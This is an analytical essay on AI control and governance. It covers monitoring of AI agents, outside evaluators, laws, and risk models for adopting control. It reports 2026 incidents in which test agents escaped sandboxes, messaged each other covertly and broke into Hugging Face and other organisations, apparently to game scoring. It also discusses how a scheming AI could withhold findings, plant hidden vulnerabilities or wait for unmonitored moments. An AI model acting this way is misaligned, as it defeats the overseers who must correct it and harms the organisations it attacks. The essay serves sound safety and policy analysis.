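Another response is to let developers publish a model only after they have shown that it is safe enough. Özcan and colleagues point out that developers currently decide this entirely on their own judgement, with no shared standards. Amodei rejects a ban on open models and prefers mandatory safety tests, controls on chips and action against distillation. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* objects that these measures favour companies that already have the most computing power.

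A test for an open model would have to cover what people could turn it into by removing its safeguards and training it further. Tests this thorough take a lot of skilled work, but AIs could do much of it. AIs might also make testing cheap enough for small developers, which would partly answer the newspaper's objection.

However, if the AI running the tests is a schemer, its reports of danger are more reliable than its reports of safety, because people can check a danger by repeating the test but can't easily check a claim that there is none. A developer would need control measures that make it hard for the AI to withhold findings, such as planting known dangers to see whether it reports them. Even then, a passed test would show only that nobody had yet found a way to make the model dangerous.

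### Oversight of computing power

Governments could also monitor or restrict the chips that developers need. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights and loses control of them, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a better chokepoint than model files because people can't copy them. Limits on chips could slow the training of new open models and keep untrustworthy users from running the largest existing ones at scale.

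They would do much less about smaller models. An earlier Epoch study found that models able to run on home computers match frontier performance within a year. So an oversight system that covered every large data centre would give at most about a year's protection against attacks that one person could carry out at home.

This response relies on control in the ordinary sense more than the others do, because governments would let certain organisations keep large data centres on the assumption that they run their own AIs safely. If a licensed company's AIs were secretly taking over its data centre, records of who had bought the chips would not help. AIs could assist with inspections, but a scheming AI could not be trusted to inspect hardware it hoped to use.

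### Hardening society's defences

AISI calls the lag a *preparation time*, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. Companies could use their AIs to find security holes before criminals with open models do. This would not depend on Chinese cooperation, as a ban would, and it would also help against closed models and human hackers.

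Whether defenders can patch software within the lag depends on how quickly people can install the fixes. Suppose people would need six months to find and fix the holes in a program, and most users would install the update within another two. If AI found and fixed the holes 30 times as fast, the whole process would take a little over two months, well within a four-month lag. But faster AI hardly helps a hospital that can replace its old equipment only once every few years.

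Fixing a vulnerability can temporarily put users at greater risk. Open-source developers often publish a fix before they send out the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. In October, Epoch reported that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. Finding more vulnerabilities is therefore of limited use unless developers also shorten the time between publishing a fix and sending out the update.

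Defenders can also struggle to get access to strong models. The programmer antirez complains that open-source maintainers outside the companies' special access programmes can't find all the bugs they could, while well-placed attackers can use strong models anyway. Hugging Face had a similar problem after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Closed models refused to help with parts of its investigation because the work looked like an attack, so it used open ones. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from open models, though the companies could fix much of the problem by giving trusted defenders wider access. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because criminals can change their methods in a week and hospitals can't.

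Biosecurity would probably take longer. AIs could help design vaccines, tests for new diseases and better screening of orders for dangerous material, but people would still have to run trials, build factories and pass laws. Making a biological weapon is harder in practice than attacking software, which may give defenders more time, but a four-month lag is far too short to build most of these defences from nothing.

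Hardening requires trusting very capable AIs with sensitive work. An AI that searches for security holes finds what it would need for its own attack, and one that writes the fixes could add hidden holes. Control can lower both risks by limiting what the AI can reach and having people and other AIs review its changes, but every review uses up part of the lag. If checking each fix doubled the time before users received it, the two-month process in the example would take the full four months, and open models would arrive just as the defenders finished.

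## What have AI companies adopted so far?

An AI that searches a company's software for security holes could do that company a lot of harm, but outsiders often can't tell how good the safeguards around it are. A company may have promised a safeguard but not built it, or built one that covers only some of what its AIs do. Even a safeguard that covers nearly everything may not work, so it also matters whether anyone outside the company has tested it.

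### OpenAI

OpenAI was monitoring some of its own AIs well before the incidents of summer 2026. In March it described a system that watches the agents its staff use to write software. IT Brief UK reports that the system had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. No real session set off the most serious alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions, or at most about one in 20,000, set off a moderate alert, and many of those came from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.

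OpenAI also said that the system had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is good evidence that it catches misbehaviour people would notice anyway, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a scheming model, which would try to hide from both employees and monitors. Testing that requires someone to attack the monitoring deliberately.

According to CNA, outside researchers estimated in a review published in October that 75 to 94 per cent of the relevant agent traffic inside OpenAI was eligible for monitoring, and they found weaknesses that the company says it has fixed. The reviewers have not checked the fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and that the work lasted from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the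 public got only a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information.

The estimate makes a real difference to Redwood's example of a company that catches 90 per cent of attacks. If the company can monitor only a share $c$ of what its AIs do, and catches a share $d$ of the attacks it monitors, it catches

$$c \times d$$

of all attacks, provided that they are spread evenly. With $d$ at 90 per cent, coverage of 75 to 94 per cent means catching about 68 to 85 per cent of attacks. The true figure could be lower, because traffic that is eligible for monitoring may still go unchecked. A schemer also has more reason than an honest but careless AI to wait for a moment when nobody is watching, so gaps in coverage matter more if the AI is scheming.

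OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. On 18 November it said it now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). An AI without tools can do little but write text, so this would close most of the gap inside the company. But this is OpenAI's own claim, and the outside review covered only the system as it stood on or before 21 July.

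Monitoring could also become less effective without anyone changing it. In June, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that developers need to make sure further training isn't just teaching models to evade monitoring better. Checking this requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

OpenAI adopted most of its other measures after the summer. In August it published a plan for tighter network and access protections, regular automated security tests, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents. It also promised to control access to model weights. By November it said it had strengthened its safeguards throughout training, testing and release, including its restrictions on internet access. If the company's account is right, some of the plan is now in place, but no outsider has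 yet reported on how well it works.

### Anthropic

Anthropic also monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. In March, METR (2026) reported that an outside attempt to defeat this monitoring had found several vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. METR said none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR substantial access to its systems and made staff available to answer questions.

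So Anthropic had a control measure in place, and let outsiders attack it, months before the review at OpenAI began. The result is harder to apply to Anthropic's current models, because control depends on the capability gap between an AI and whatever checks it, and the company has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6. Some of the security issues Anthropic fixed in the autumn presumably also existed while it was already relying on its monitoring.

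### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind has described an approach close to Redwood's. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at the company propose the same two lines of defence, the second being monitoring and limits on access. In September 2025 the company extended some of the safety reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework to large-scale internal deployment. These documents set out intentions and don't show how much of Google's own AI use is monitored in this way.

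Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, which are mainly misuse problems. xAI's August 2025 framework included loss of control, but relied largely on measuring how often its models lied. That tests a model's behaviour but doesn't limit what a dishonest model could do.

The Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to explain how they would manage severe risks, but each company chooses its own measures. Some Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier that control would be worth applying to the copies of their models they run themselves, even if they also publish the weights.

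### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, while testing how well its models could hack, OpenAI learned how much its safeguards left uncovered. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and the rest of the company, and disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that it had never released was responsible for most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

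AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to METR figures in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and 700 of them joined the attack.

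Agents had already begun communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May. In early July they caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff investigated and locked down the software involved, but didn't yet understand the scale of what was happening. The company has since admitted that these early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

The delay matters because detecting an AI's misbehaviour helps only if the company then acts on it. At OpenAI, at least seven weeks passed between the first signs and the discovery that its agents had attacked another company. This didn't require skilful concealment, because staff saw some of the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

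Anthropic's incidents came to light on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three Claude models, one of them internal, broke into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) explains that the models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed off but that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

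Meta also said that its AI systems had gone rogue, ITPro reports. There may be many more cases. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation in a lawsuit and depends on what counts as an incident. Such counts are also hard to compare across companies, because a company that monitors its AIs closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

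### Whether control failed

In OpenAI's test, the AIs defeated the sandbox, which was a control measure in Redwood's sense because it limited what they could reach. The test ran without the guardrails that OpenAI uses for its public products, which the company says would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The company found that its agents' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the normal ChatGPT set-up.

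A hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs AIs on this scale. If an AI misbehaved in one session in 10,000, the reduction would bring that down to one in a million, which would still leave about 20 cases over 20 million sessions. The company would have to notice those cases and respond faster than it did in July.

Anthropic's sandboxes were not properly sealed to begin with, so its incidents are better evidence that a safeguard was applied badly than that the AIs overcame one. Supporters of control recommend combining isolation, monitoring and quick human review, but on these accounts neither company was doing so where things went wrong. The incidents don't refute the strategy, but they are a reason not to assume that companies will apply it everywhere it is needed.

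Developers are especially tempted to leave safeguards off when they test models for dangerous abilities. To measure how well a model can hack, a developer must remove whatever makes the model refuse. But it can keep a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm, since the monitor would hardly affect the score. In this case, the developer could probably have received a warning without making the test less accurate.

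The agents were not necessarily scheming. OpenAI describes their actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test, and METR concluded in an August report that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked. An AI rewarded in training for high scores may look for any way to get them, including ways its developer never intended, even if it has no goal of gaining power and no long-term plan. The agents' notes support this reading, since a scheming AI that was waiting for a later opportunity would probably have been more discreet. The notes are full of capital letters and exclamation marks, and one agent called the recovery of Hugging Face credentials a "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!"

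The evidence about motives is limited, though. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's own report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. He thinks the company wrongly treats the problem as mostly ordinary.

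The same safeguards can stop an agent that wants a better score and one that wants power, so motive matters less for control than it might seem. But a safeguard that catches agents that make little effort to hide might still miss a schemer. OpenAI's claim that its normal guardrails would have caught the July attack is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether they would catch a schemer.

The incidents also bear on Kulveit's argument that visible accidents push people to act. The Hugging Face accident was visible, and of a kind Greenblatt had expected to be rare. Within about two months, the heads of two leading companies had promised to let outsiders in. Both companies also paused some of their work. Much of what follows might not have happened if OpenAI had quietly stopped its agents in May.

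### Outside evaluators

Control depends on a company's behaviour as well as its models, so it is hard to judge from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: whether a company's monitors cover all its uses of AI, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Testing a finished model shortly before release reveals little about either. It would also have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AIs for scheming, therefore wants *embedded evaluators* of the kind Amodei proposed, with access like an employee's.

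Anthropic has come closest to this. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to tools similar to those its own risk assessment teams use. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It can also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of evaluator, the lowest of which needs the company's permission to publish.

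OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Later that month the company published principles for outside assessors, which give it time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

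| Evaluator | Company | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | risks, incidents and safety practices | redactions in a few categories |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether this would be detectable | four months, restricted contact with staff |
| METR | OpenAI | misbehaviour during one very large training run | narrower than METR had proposed |
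| Transluce | OpenAI | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks, no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | what happens inside models during training | findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's part is the most relevant to control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting safeguards, whether tests can provoke models into doing so, whether models have tried it inside OpenAI, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The last two questions concern OpenAI's actual use of AI, which outsiders have seldom been able to examine. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second, broader test of the company's monitoring but have not settled what it will cover. That test would be the first outside check on the expansion OpenAI announced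 in November.

Many researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantial conversation.

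Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He is still glad the projects are happening and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired go further, saying the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they had also worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Fair or not, the firings could make other employees less willing to talk.

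OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI may not remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. This last right is valuable because readers will at least know where the investigation stopped. The critics still have the stronger argument about the promise itself, because someone who can't read Slack and can speak freely only to people on a list doesn't have an employee's access in any ordinary sense.

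Anthropic faces a different complaint, about who pays its evaluator. Its first embedded evaluator, announced on 18 September, was the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. The two firms have run a joint business group since the previous December. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they check.

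Accenture doesn't seem to meet that standard. Its role is also in tension with Anthropic's statement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic agrees that in the long run, funding for evaluators should come from governments or a shared pool.

METR has a stronger claim to independence, though it too has critics. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it has accepted access and free use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It needs that access for its work, and a company it displeased could withdraw it. METR's criticism of Anthropic's public risk report suggests that it is willing to take that risk.

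### What the accord and the laws require

All of this access is voluntary. The strongest shared promise is the White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its four agreements help keep that promise. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In business, "internal controls" usually means procedures for managing a company, so this commitment may not require any safeguard against a hostile AI. Nobody can sue a signatory for breaking the accord.

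California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, is more relevant to control. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. Developers could manage these risks by monitoring models and limiting their permissions, but the law doesn't require either measure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach.

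Illinois also has an audit law. An audit can show whether a company does what it said it would do, and evidence on that is thinner than on anything else covered here. But an audit will make a company adopt control only if the company's own plan or the auditors' standard includes it. A developer with a vague plan could pass more easily than one that had promised to monitor every agent.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines. An accompanying voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among the risks. Like the American laws, the Act lets developers decide how to reduce the risk, so it does not specifically require control. Its duties apply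 mainly to models that companies offer on the European market. It is less clear how far they cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one that did most of the damage in July.

The authorities could also use existing law to pressure developers. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, and California's lawsuit could make it expensive for OpenAI to leave its agents poorly guarded. If a court agreed that OpenAI should have monitored those tests, other developers would have a financial reason to monitor theirs, even without a law that mentions control.

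## What would wider adoption change?

Lawsuits, audits and outside evaluators may push more companies to adopt control measures. Each company's measures work only on its own AIs, so the benefit depends on how much of the total danger comes from the companies that adopt them.

The example below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that one developer's chance of causing a catastrophe doesn't depend on what happens to the others. If $r_i$ is the risk from developer $i$, the chance that at least one of $n$ developers causes a catastrophe is

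$$R = 1 - (1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n)$$

### One leader, every company, and everyone else

Suppose that five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that control cuts a company's risk to 2 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is not extreme by the estimate in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, where Shlegeris writes that he expects AI companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 per cent risk of AI takeover per year. The cut to 2 per cent requires at least four fifths of the original risk to come from scheming, because control does much less about other risks.

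The last column adds 100 outside operators who run capable open-weight models without safeguards, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Companies that adopt control | Total risk from the five companies | Total risk with 100 outside operators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 78% |
| One | 36% | 76% |
| Four | 17% | 70% |
| All five | 9.6% | 67% |

If only one company adopts control, the total risk of disaster falls by about five percentage points. The fifth company to adopt it lowers the risk by more than seven points, because the other four are by then unlikely to cause a disaster. Persuading the last company is therefore worth more effort than persuading the first, though the last will probably be the hardest to persuade.

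Once open models are circulating, full adoption by the companies still leaves a 67 per cent risk of catastrophe. It raises the chance of avoiding one by about half, from 22 to 33 per cent, the same proportional gain as without the outside operators. Even with full adoption, each outside operator's risk would have to fall about eightfold, to 0.12 per cent, to bring the total below 20 per cent, and safeguards inside the companies can't directly achieve that. The result depends heavily on a guess about how much risk each outside operator poses. If it were 0.1 per cent, full adoption would cut the total from 47 to 18 per cent.

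The companies are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. Suppose the leader has the strongest AI and a 30 per cent risk, while the other four have 5 per cent each. The total risk is then 43 per cent, excluding outside operators. If only the leader adopts control and cuts its risk fivefold, the total falls to 23 per cent. If only the other four adopt control and each cuts its risk fivefold, the total falls only to 33 per cent. The number of companies that have adopted control can therefore be a misleading guide to how far the total risk has fallen.

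### When one company's risk affects another's

Real risks would not be independent, because companies that relied on the same safeguards would tend to fail together if those safeguards shared a hidden flaw. In the extreme case, where either all five companies fail or none do, the chance of any failure under full adoption is 2 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent if the risks were independent. A disaster would be less likely, but if one happened, no company would have a safely controlled AI left to help with it.

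When companies train similar models, one company's discoveries are also useful to the others. In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Shlegeris notes that a developer might become confident that its model is scheming after learning that many similarly trained models are. One company's monitoring could therefore protect people from another's AI, if the first company shared what it found and the second acted on it.

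A leader could do more by using its controlled AIs to strengthen everyone's defences. Suppose only the leader adopts control, but its AIs find and fix enough security holes to halve every other company's and outside operator's risk. In the example with equal companies, the total risk falls from 76 to 52 per cent. Full adoption without better defences would leave it at 67 per cent, so how a leader uses its controlled AIs could matter more than whether its rivals copy its safeguards. However, halving everyone else's risk is an ambitious assumption, and the leader would have to use scarce AI labour on other people's security.

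The leader's work can also make others more dangerous. Shlegeris points out that advances in capability spread between companies through products, new employees, conversations at parties and hacking. If control lets a leader get more capability research out of AIs it doesn't trust, a rival with no safeguards may end up with some of the results.

A company that refuses control could undo some of its benefit at companies that have adopted it, because one company's failure could make the others less careful. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that once an AI had escaped, developers would be in a real rush and would hate to lose half their productivity to safeguards. Suppose four companies have adopted control and a fifth has not. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the fifth company's AI escapes and frightens the others into dropping their safeguards, the total risk rises from 17 to 22 per cent.

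### Ten people in a careless company

A few employees may still be able to reduce the risk at a company whose leaders refuse to adopt control. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagines a company that occasionally talks about AI risk but where only ten employees take scheming seriously. Because the company lets staff start their own projects, the ten can build safeguards as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them.

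He sometimes imagines that the ten have about 3 per cent of the company's computing power. They have very little goodwill, so if a safeguard makes a colleague's work harder, the company will remove it. They can use complicated methods as long as only they have to deal with the complications. For example, other teams could send them records of what the company's AI agents have done, and the ten could search these for signs of an attack. The people who build the agents would not have to change anything.

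Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that a larger effort, in which the safety team could change how the agents work, might drastically reduce the risk. It might also make the agents less capable, and it would need much more company support than ten people are likely to get. He thought he knew of roughly 40 measures that would together remove much of the problem, none of which seemed very hard. But he had become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies would have the time or desire to adopt.

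In the five-company example, if ten people only halved the risk at the one company that refused control, they would cut the total risk from 17 to 12 per cent. That is most of the reduction from full adoption, which would lower the total to 9.6 per cent.

Readers doubted that the ten safety researchers would get 3 per cent of the computing power, since they would be only 1 per cent of the research staff in a company with 1,000 researchers. One reader, who had argued for 3 per cent, thought they could get more than their share because the company would want some of their projects for other reasons, such as a model that gives better forecasts or advice. Another lowered the estimate from 1 per cent to about 0.3, because safety work usually needs less computing power and a careless company would value it less than its other research. He didn't think this ruled out useful work. A third thought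 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, which worked on aligning superintelligence, before it withdrew the promise.

The lower figures are more plausible, because a company that doesn't believe in a danger has little reason to spend much on guarding against it. Ten people in a thousand would not be unusually few. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates from public information that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at one of five large AI developers, and less than 1 per cent at another.

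The objection about friction is more serious than the one about computing power. One reader thought that almost nothing useful can be done without affecting other people's work, even if that only means asking a busy colleague how a system works. Another agreed, saying that people in a hurry get something just about working and move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. The reply was that the first reader was generalising from Google, where systems are unusually complicated.

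A monitor that also caught ordinary failures, such as users tricking the model into breaking its rules, might offer such a benefit by improving the company's product. Some companies have also promised to protect their models from malicious employees, which requires many of the same measures as AI control. The ten could therefore justify a safeguard to managers who don't believe AIs would act as spies by presenting it as protection against human spies. Shlegeris was not confident that companies would keep these promises in time.

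A company could make the safety team's work nearly impossible without meaning to. It might keep its departments so separate that the team couldn't see what other departments were doing, or it might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. If AIs did most of the work, a small trusted group could build the most advanced system in secret, and the ten people on the safety team couldn't monitor it because they wouldn't know about it.

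Shlegeris's supporters in the discussion accepted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would probably achieve little, and that some of the ten would need a talent for office politics, which is rare in the field. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on the person's skills.

Cheap safeguards that can be brought in from outside matter so much because the ten insiders are limited in what they can do. Far more people who worry about misalignment will work outside the careless company than inside it, and they can do the slow work of inventing a safeguard, testing it and making it simple to install. The ten then only have to install it. They can't use a method that needs a large budget or the chief executive's support, however well it works elsewhere.

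Shlegeris thinks responsible companies' priorities should depend on who is careless. If the careless company leads the field, those behind it should perhaps put research the leader can use ahead of reducing the risk from their own AIs. The example with unequal companies narrowly supports this. If the four smaller companies each cut their own risk from 5 to 1 per cent, the total falls from 43 to 33 per cent, but it falls to 31 if they instead produce safeguards that halve the leader's 30 per cent risk.

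If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, the staff at a careless company should concentrate on keeping it from causing a disaster. They can leave research that benefits everyone to people at more careful companies.

Exporting research can be difficult because a careless company might distrust work done elsewhere or stop its own staff from publishing evidence of danger. A commenter on Shlegeris's 2026 essay also worried that improvements in hacking could erase much of the gain from cheap safeguards, because an AI could attack the monitoring software.

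In that essay, Shlegeris still considers it reasonably likely that small teams using methods that demand little of a company will be an important source of safety. But he is "less into this theory of change" than he was, and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. These measures are still worth developing, since they would also help a company under more pressure. His change of mind is a reason not to count on them as the main protection at a company that refuses all other measures.

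### Would a company stop after catching its AI?

Redwood's standard counts catching an AI in the act as a success, and the example's 2 per cent figure makes sense only if companies respond well to a catch. Redwood's *Catching AIs red-handed* gives two reasons for the standard. A company with proof that its AI tried to escape might stop using it. If the company kept using the AI, it could study the attempt and make the next one less likely to succeed. Redwood's 2024 essay on control made the stronger claim that a catch makes a shutdown "far more likely".

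Redwood asks companies to promise in advance to stop using an AI that has tried to escape, and admits that this may seem an absurdly small request. The promise should come early because many people would resist a shutdown when the time came. For example, customers often want contracts that penalise a company when its model is unavailable. The company could write an exception for escape attempts into those contracts beforehand.

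By August 2024, Shlegeris himself was questioning this part of the argument, in an essay published by Redwood Research on whether catching an AI misbehaving would convince developers to slow down or withdraw it. He later told 80,000 Hours that he already put the chance of misalignment at about 30 per cent, so becoming certain would only roughly triple his estimate. He thought people who had been very sceptical would probably remain so and say that AIs do strange things sometimes. A rival that wanted to keep going could claim that the company had trained its AI to misbehave, perhaps to bring regulation down on everyone. Such training would be easy to do, and the claim would be almost impossible to disprove.

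Suppose an apparent escape attempt is 100 times as likely if the AI is scheming as if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of scheming should now be about 98 per cent sure, while someone who put the chance at 0.1 per cent should be only about 9 per cent sure. Both have responded rationally to the same evidence, but the sceptic can still say that scheming is probably not the explanation, so catching the attempt may change very little if the sceptic runs the company.

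A company might also have a good reason to continue, such as a larger danger from other AIs. In *Handling schemers*, Shlegeris therefore asks what happens if a catch leads to no shutdown at all. Let $q_k$ be the chance that the AI succeeds before the company catches it again, after $k$ earlier catches. The chance that the company gets through $n$ rounds safely is

$$P(\text{safe}) = (1-q_0)(1-q_1)\cdots(1-q_{n-1})$$

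If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing disaster in each round and the company learns nothing, the cumulative chance reaches 65 per cent after ten rounds. If the company learns enough from each catch to halve the AI's chance in the next round, the cumulative chance never rises above about 19 per cent. So catching the AI reduces later risk even without a shutdown, but only if the company studies what happened and improves its safeguards.

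Shlegeris expects learning of this kind to be fairly quick. He guesses that keeping a known schemer in use would bring a company's total risk to only one to five times what it had already run before the first catch. In the five-company example, doubling each company's risk from 2 to 4 per cent would raise the combined risk from 9.6 to 18 per cent. A fivefold increase would return each company's risk to 10 per cent and the combined risk to 41 per cent, as if none of them had adopted control. Within the range of his guess, adopting control could therefore reduce the combined risk greatly or not at all.

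He thinks a company that finds clear evidence of scheming in a model it uses should, as a bare minimum, disclose the evidence and halt virtually all use of every model at least as capable. It should resume only if independent experts conclude that this is the company's best way to reduce risk, and it should first publish their names and the reasons. He guesses that real companies would be less responsible than this.

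The reactions to the incidents of 2026 are the closest thing to a test, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face may not have been scheming. Companies did more than his most pessimistic remarks suggest. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, paused some of its training and later shelved a model. Much of the press also treated the attack as a warning about AI itself. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists coverage that includes the headline "OpenAI's Models Went Rogue".

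But his prediction about sceptics came true. According to *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public, but why would they?*, a prominent faction dismissed the events as engineering failures and called it dangerous to describe the AIs in human terms. These sceptics didn't need to claim that anyone had rigged the AI, because poor engineering was part of the explanation. The same account reports that a more capable internal model of the Astra class hacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and calls this incident far more serious. OpenAI had nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

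Although this was a different model and OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, the release suggests that a company that catches its AI doing something alarming is likely to pause, make repairs and continue. That fits Redwood's second reason for valuing a catch much better than its first. Evidence of deliberate scheming might provoke a stronger reaction, but it would be easier to dispute than a break-in that another company discovered on its own servers.

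### Whether adoption breeds false confidence

Wider adoption could also make people feel safer than they are. Greenblatt fears that staff would confuse control with alignment. That risk becomes more serious if every leading company can say it controls its AIs, because governments and the public may relax too.

Companies might then offset the added safety by taking more risks. Suppose control cuts one AI deployment's risk from 10 to 2 per cent, and the company responds by running five equally risky deployments instead of one. If the risks are independent, the total risk is 9.6 per cent, close to the original 10. If the company's tests were too optimistic, and deployments that passed them really carry a 5 per cent risk each, the total is 23 per cent, more than double the risk of a single deployment without control.

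Pressure from outsiders can make this worse. In *Efficient tradeoffs*, Shlegeris explains that a company trying to satisfy regulators, the public or its own poorly informed staff may not choose the measures that reduce the risk most. Outside assessors have to focus on points they can justify to their audience, so the company will focus on those points too, and the result may be what he calls safety theatre.

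He also doubts that a legal limit on risk would solve the problem. It would work well in principle, because each company could look for the cheapest way to meet it. But he expects the real risk to be so high that any regulator who recognized it would demand something far more drastic. If companies officially met a sensible limit, he would almost certainly conclude that their risk assessments were wrong.

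The main reply, from Shlegeris, is that competition will make companies run these AIs whether or not they have good safeguards. If he is right, control tests don't lead companies to run AIs they would otherwise hold back, and without control they would run the same AIs with less protection.

Control may also be harder to fake than alignment, because outsiders can test safeguards more reliably than an AI's motives. Shlegeris says he was enthusiastic about control partly for this reason, since it can be useful even at a company that isn't sincerely trying to make it work. Redwood itself warns that control tests may greatly understate the risk, which gives outsiders grounds to challenge a company that treats a passed test as proof of safety.

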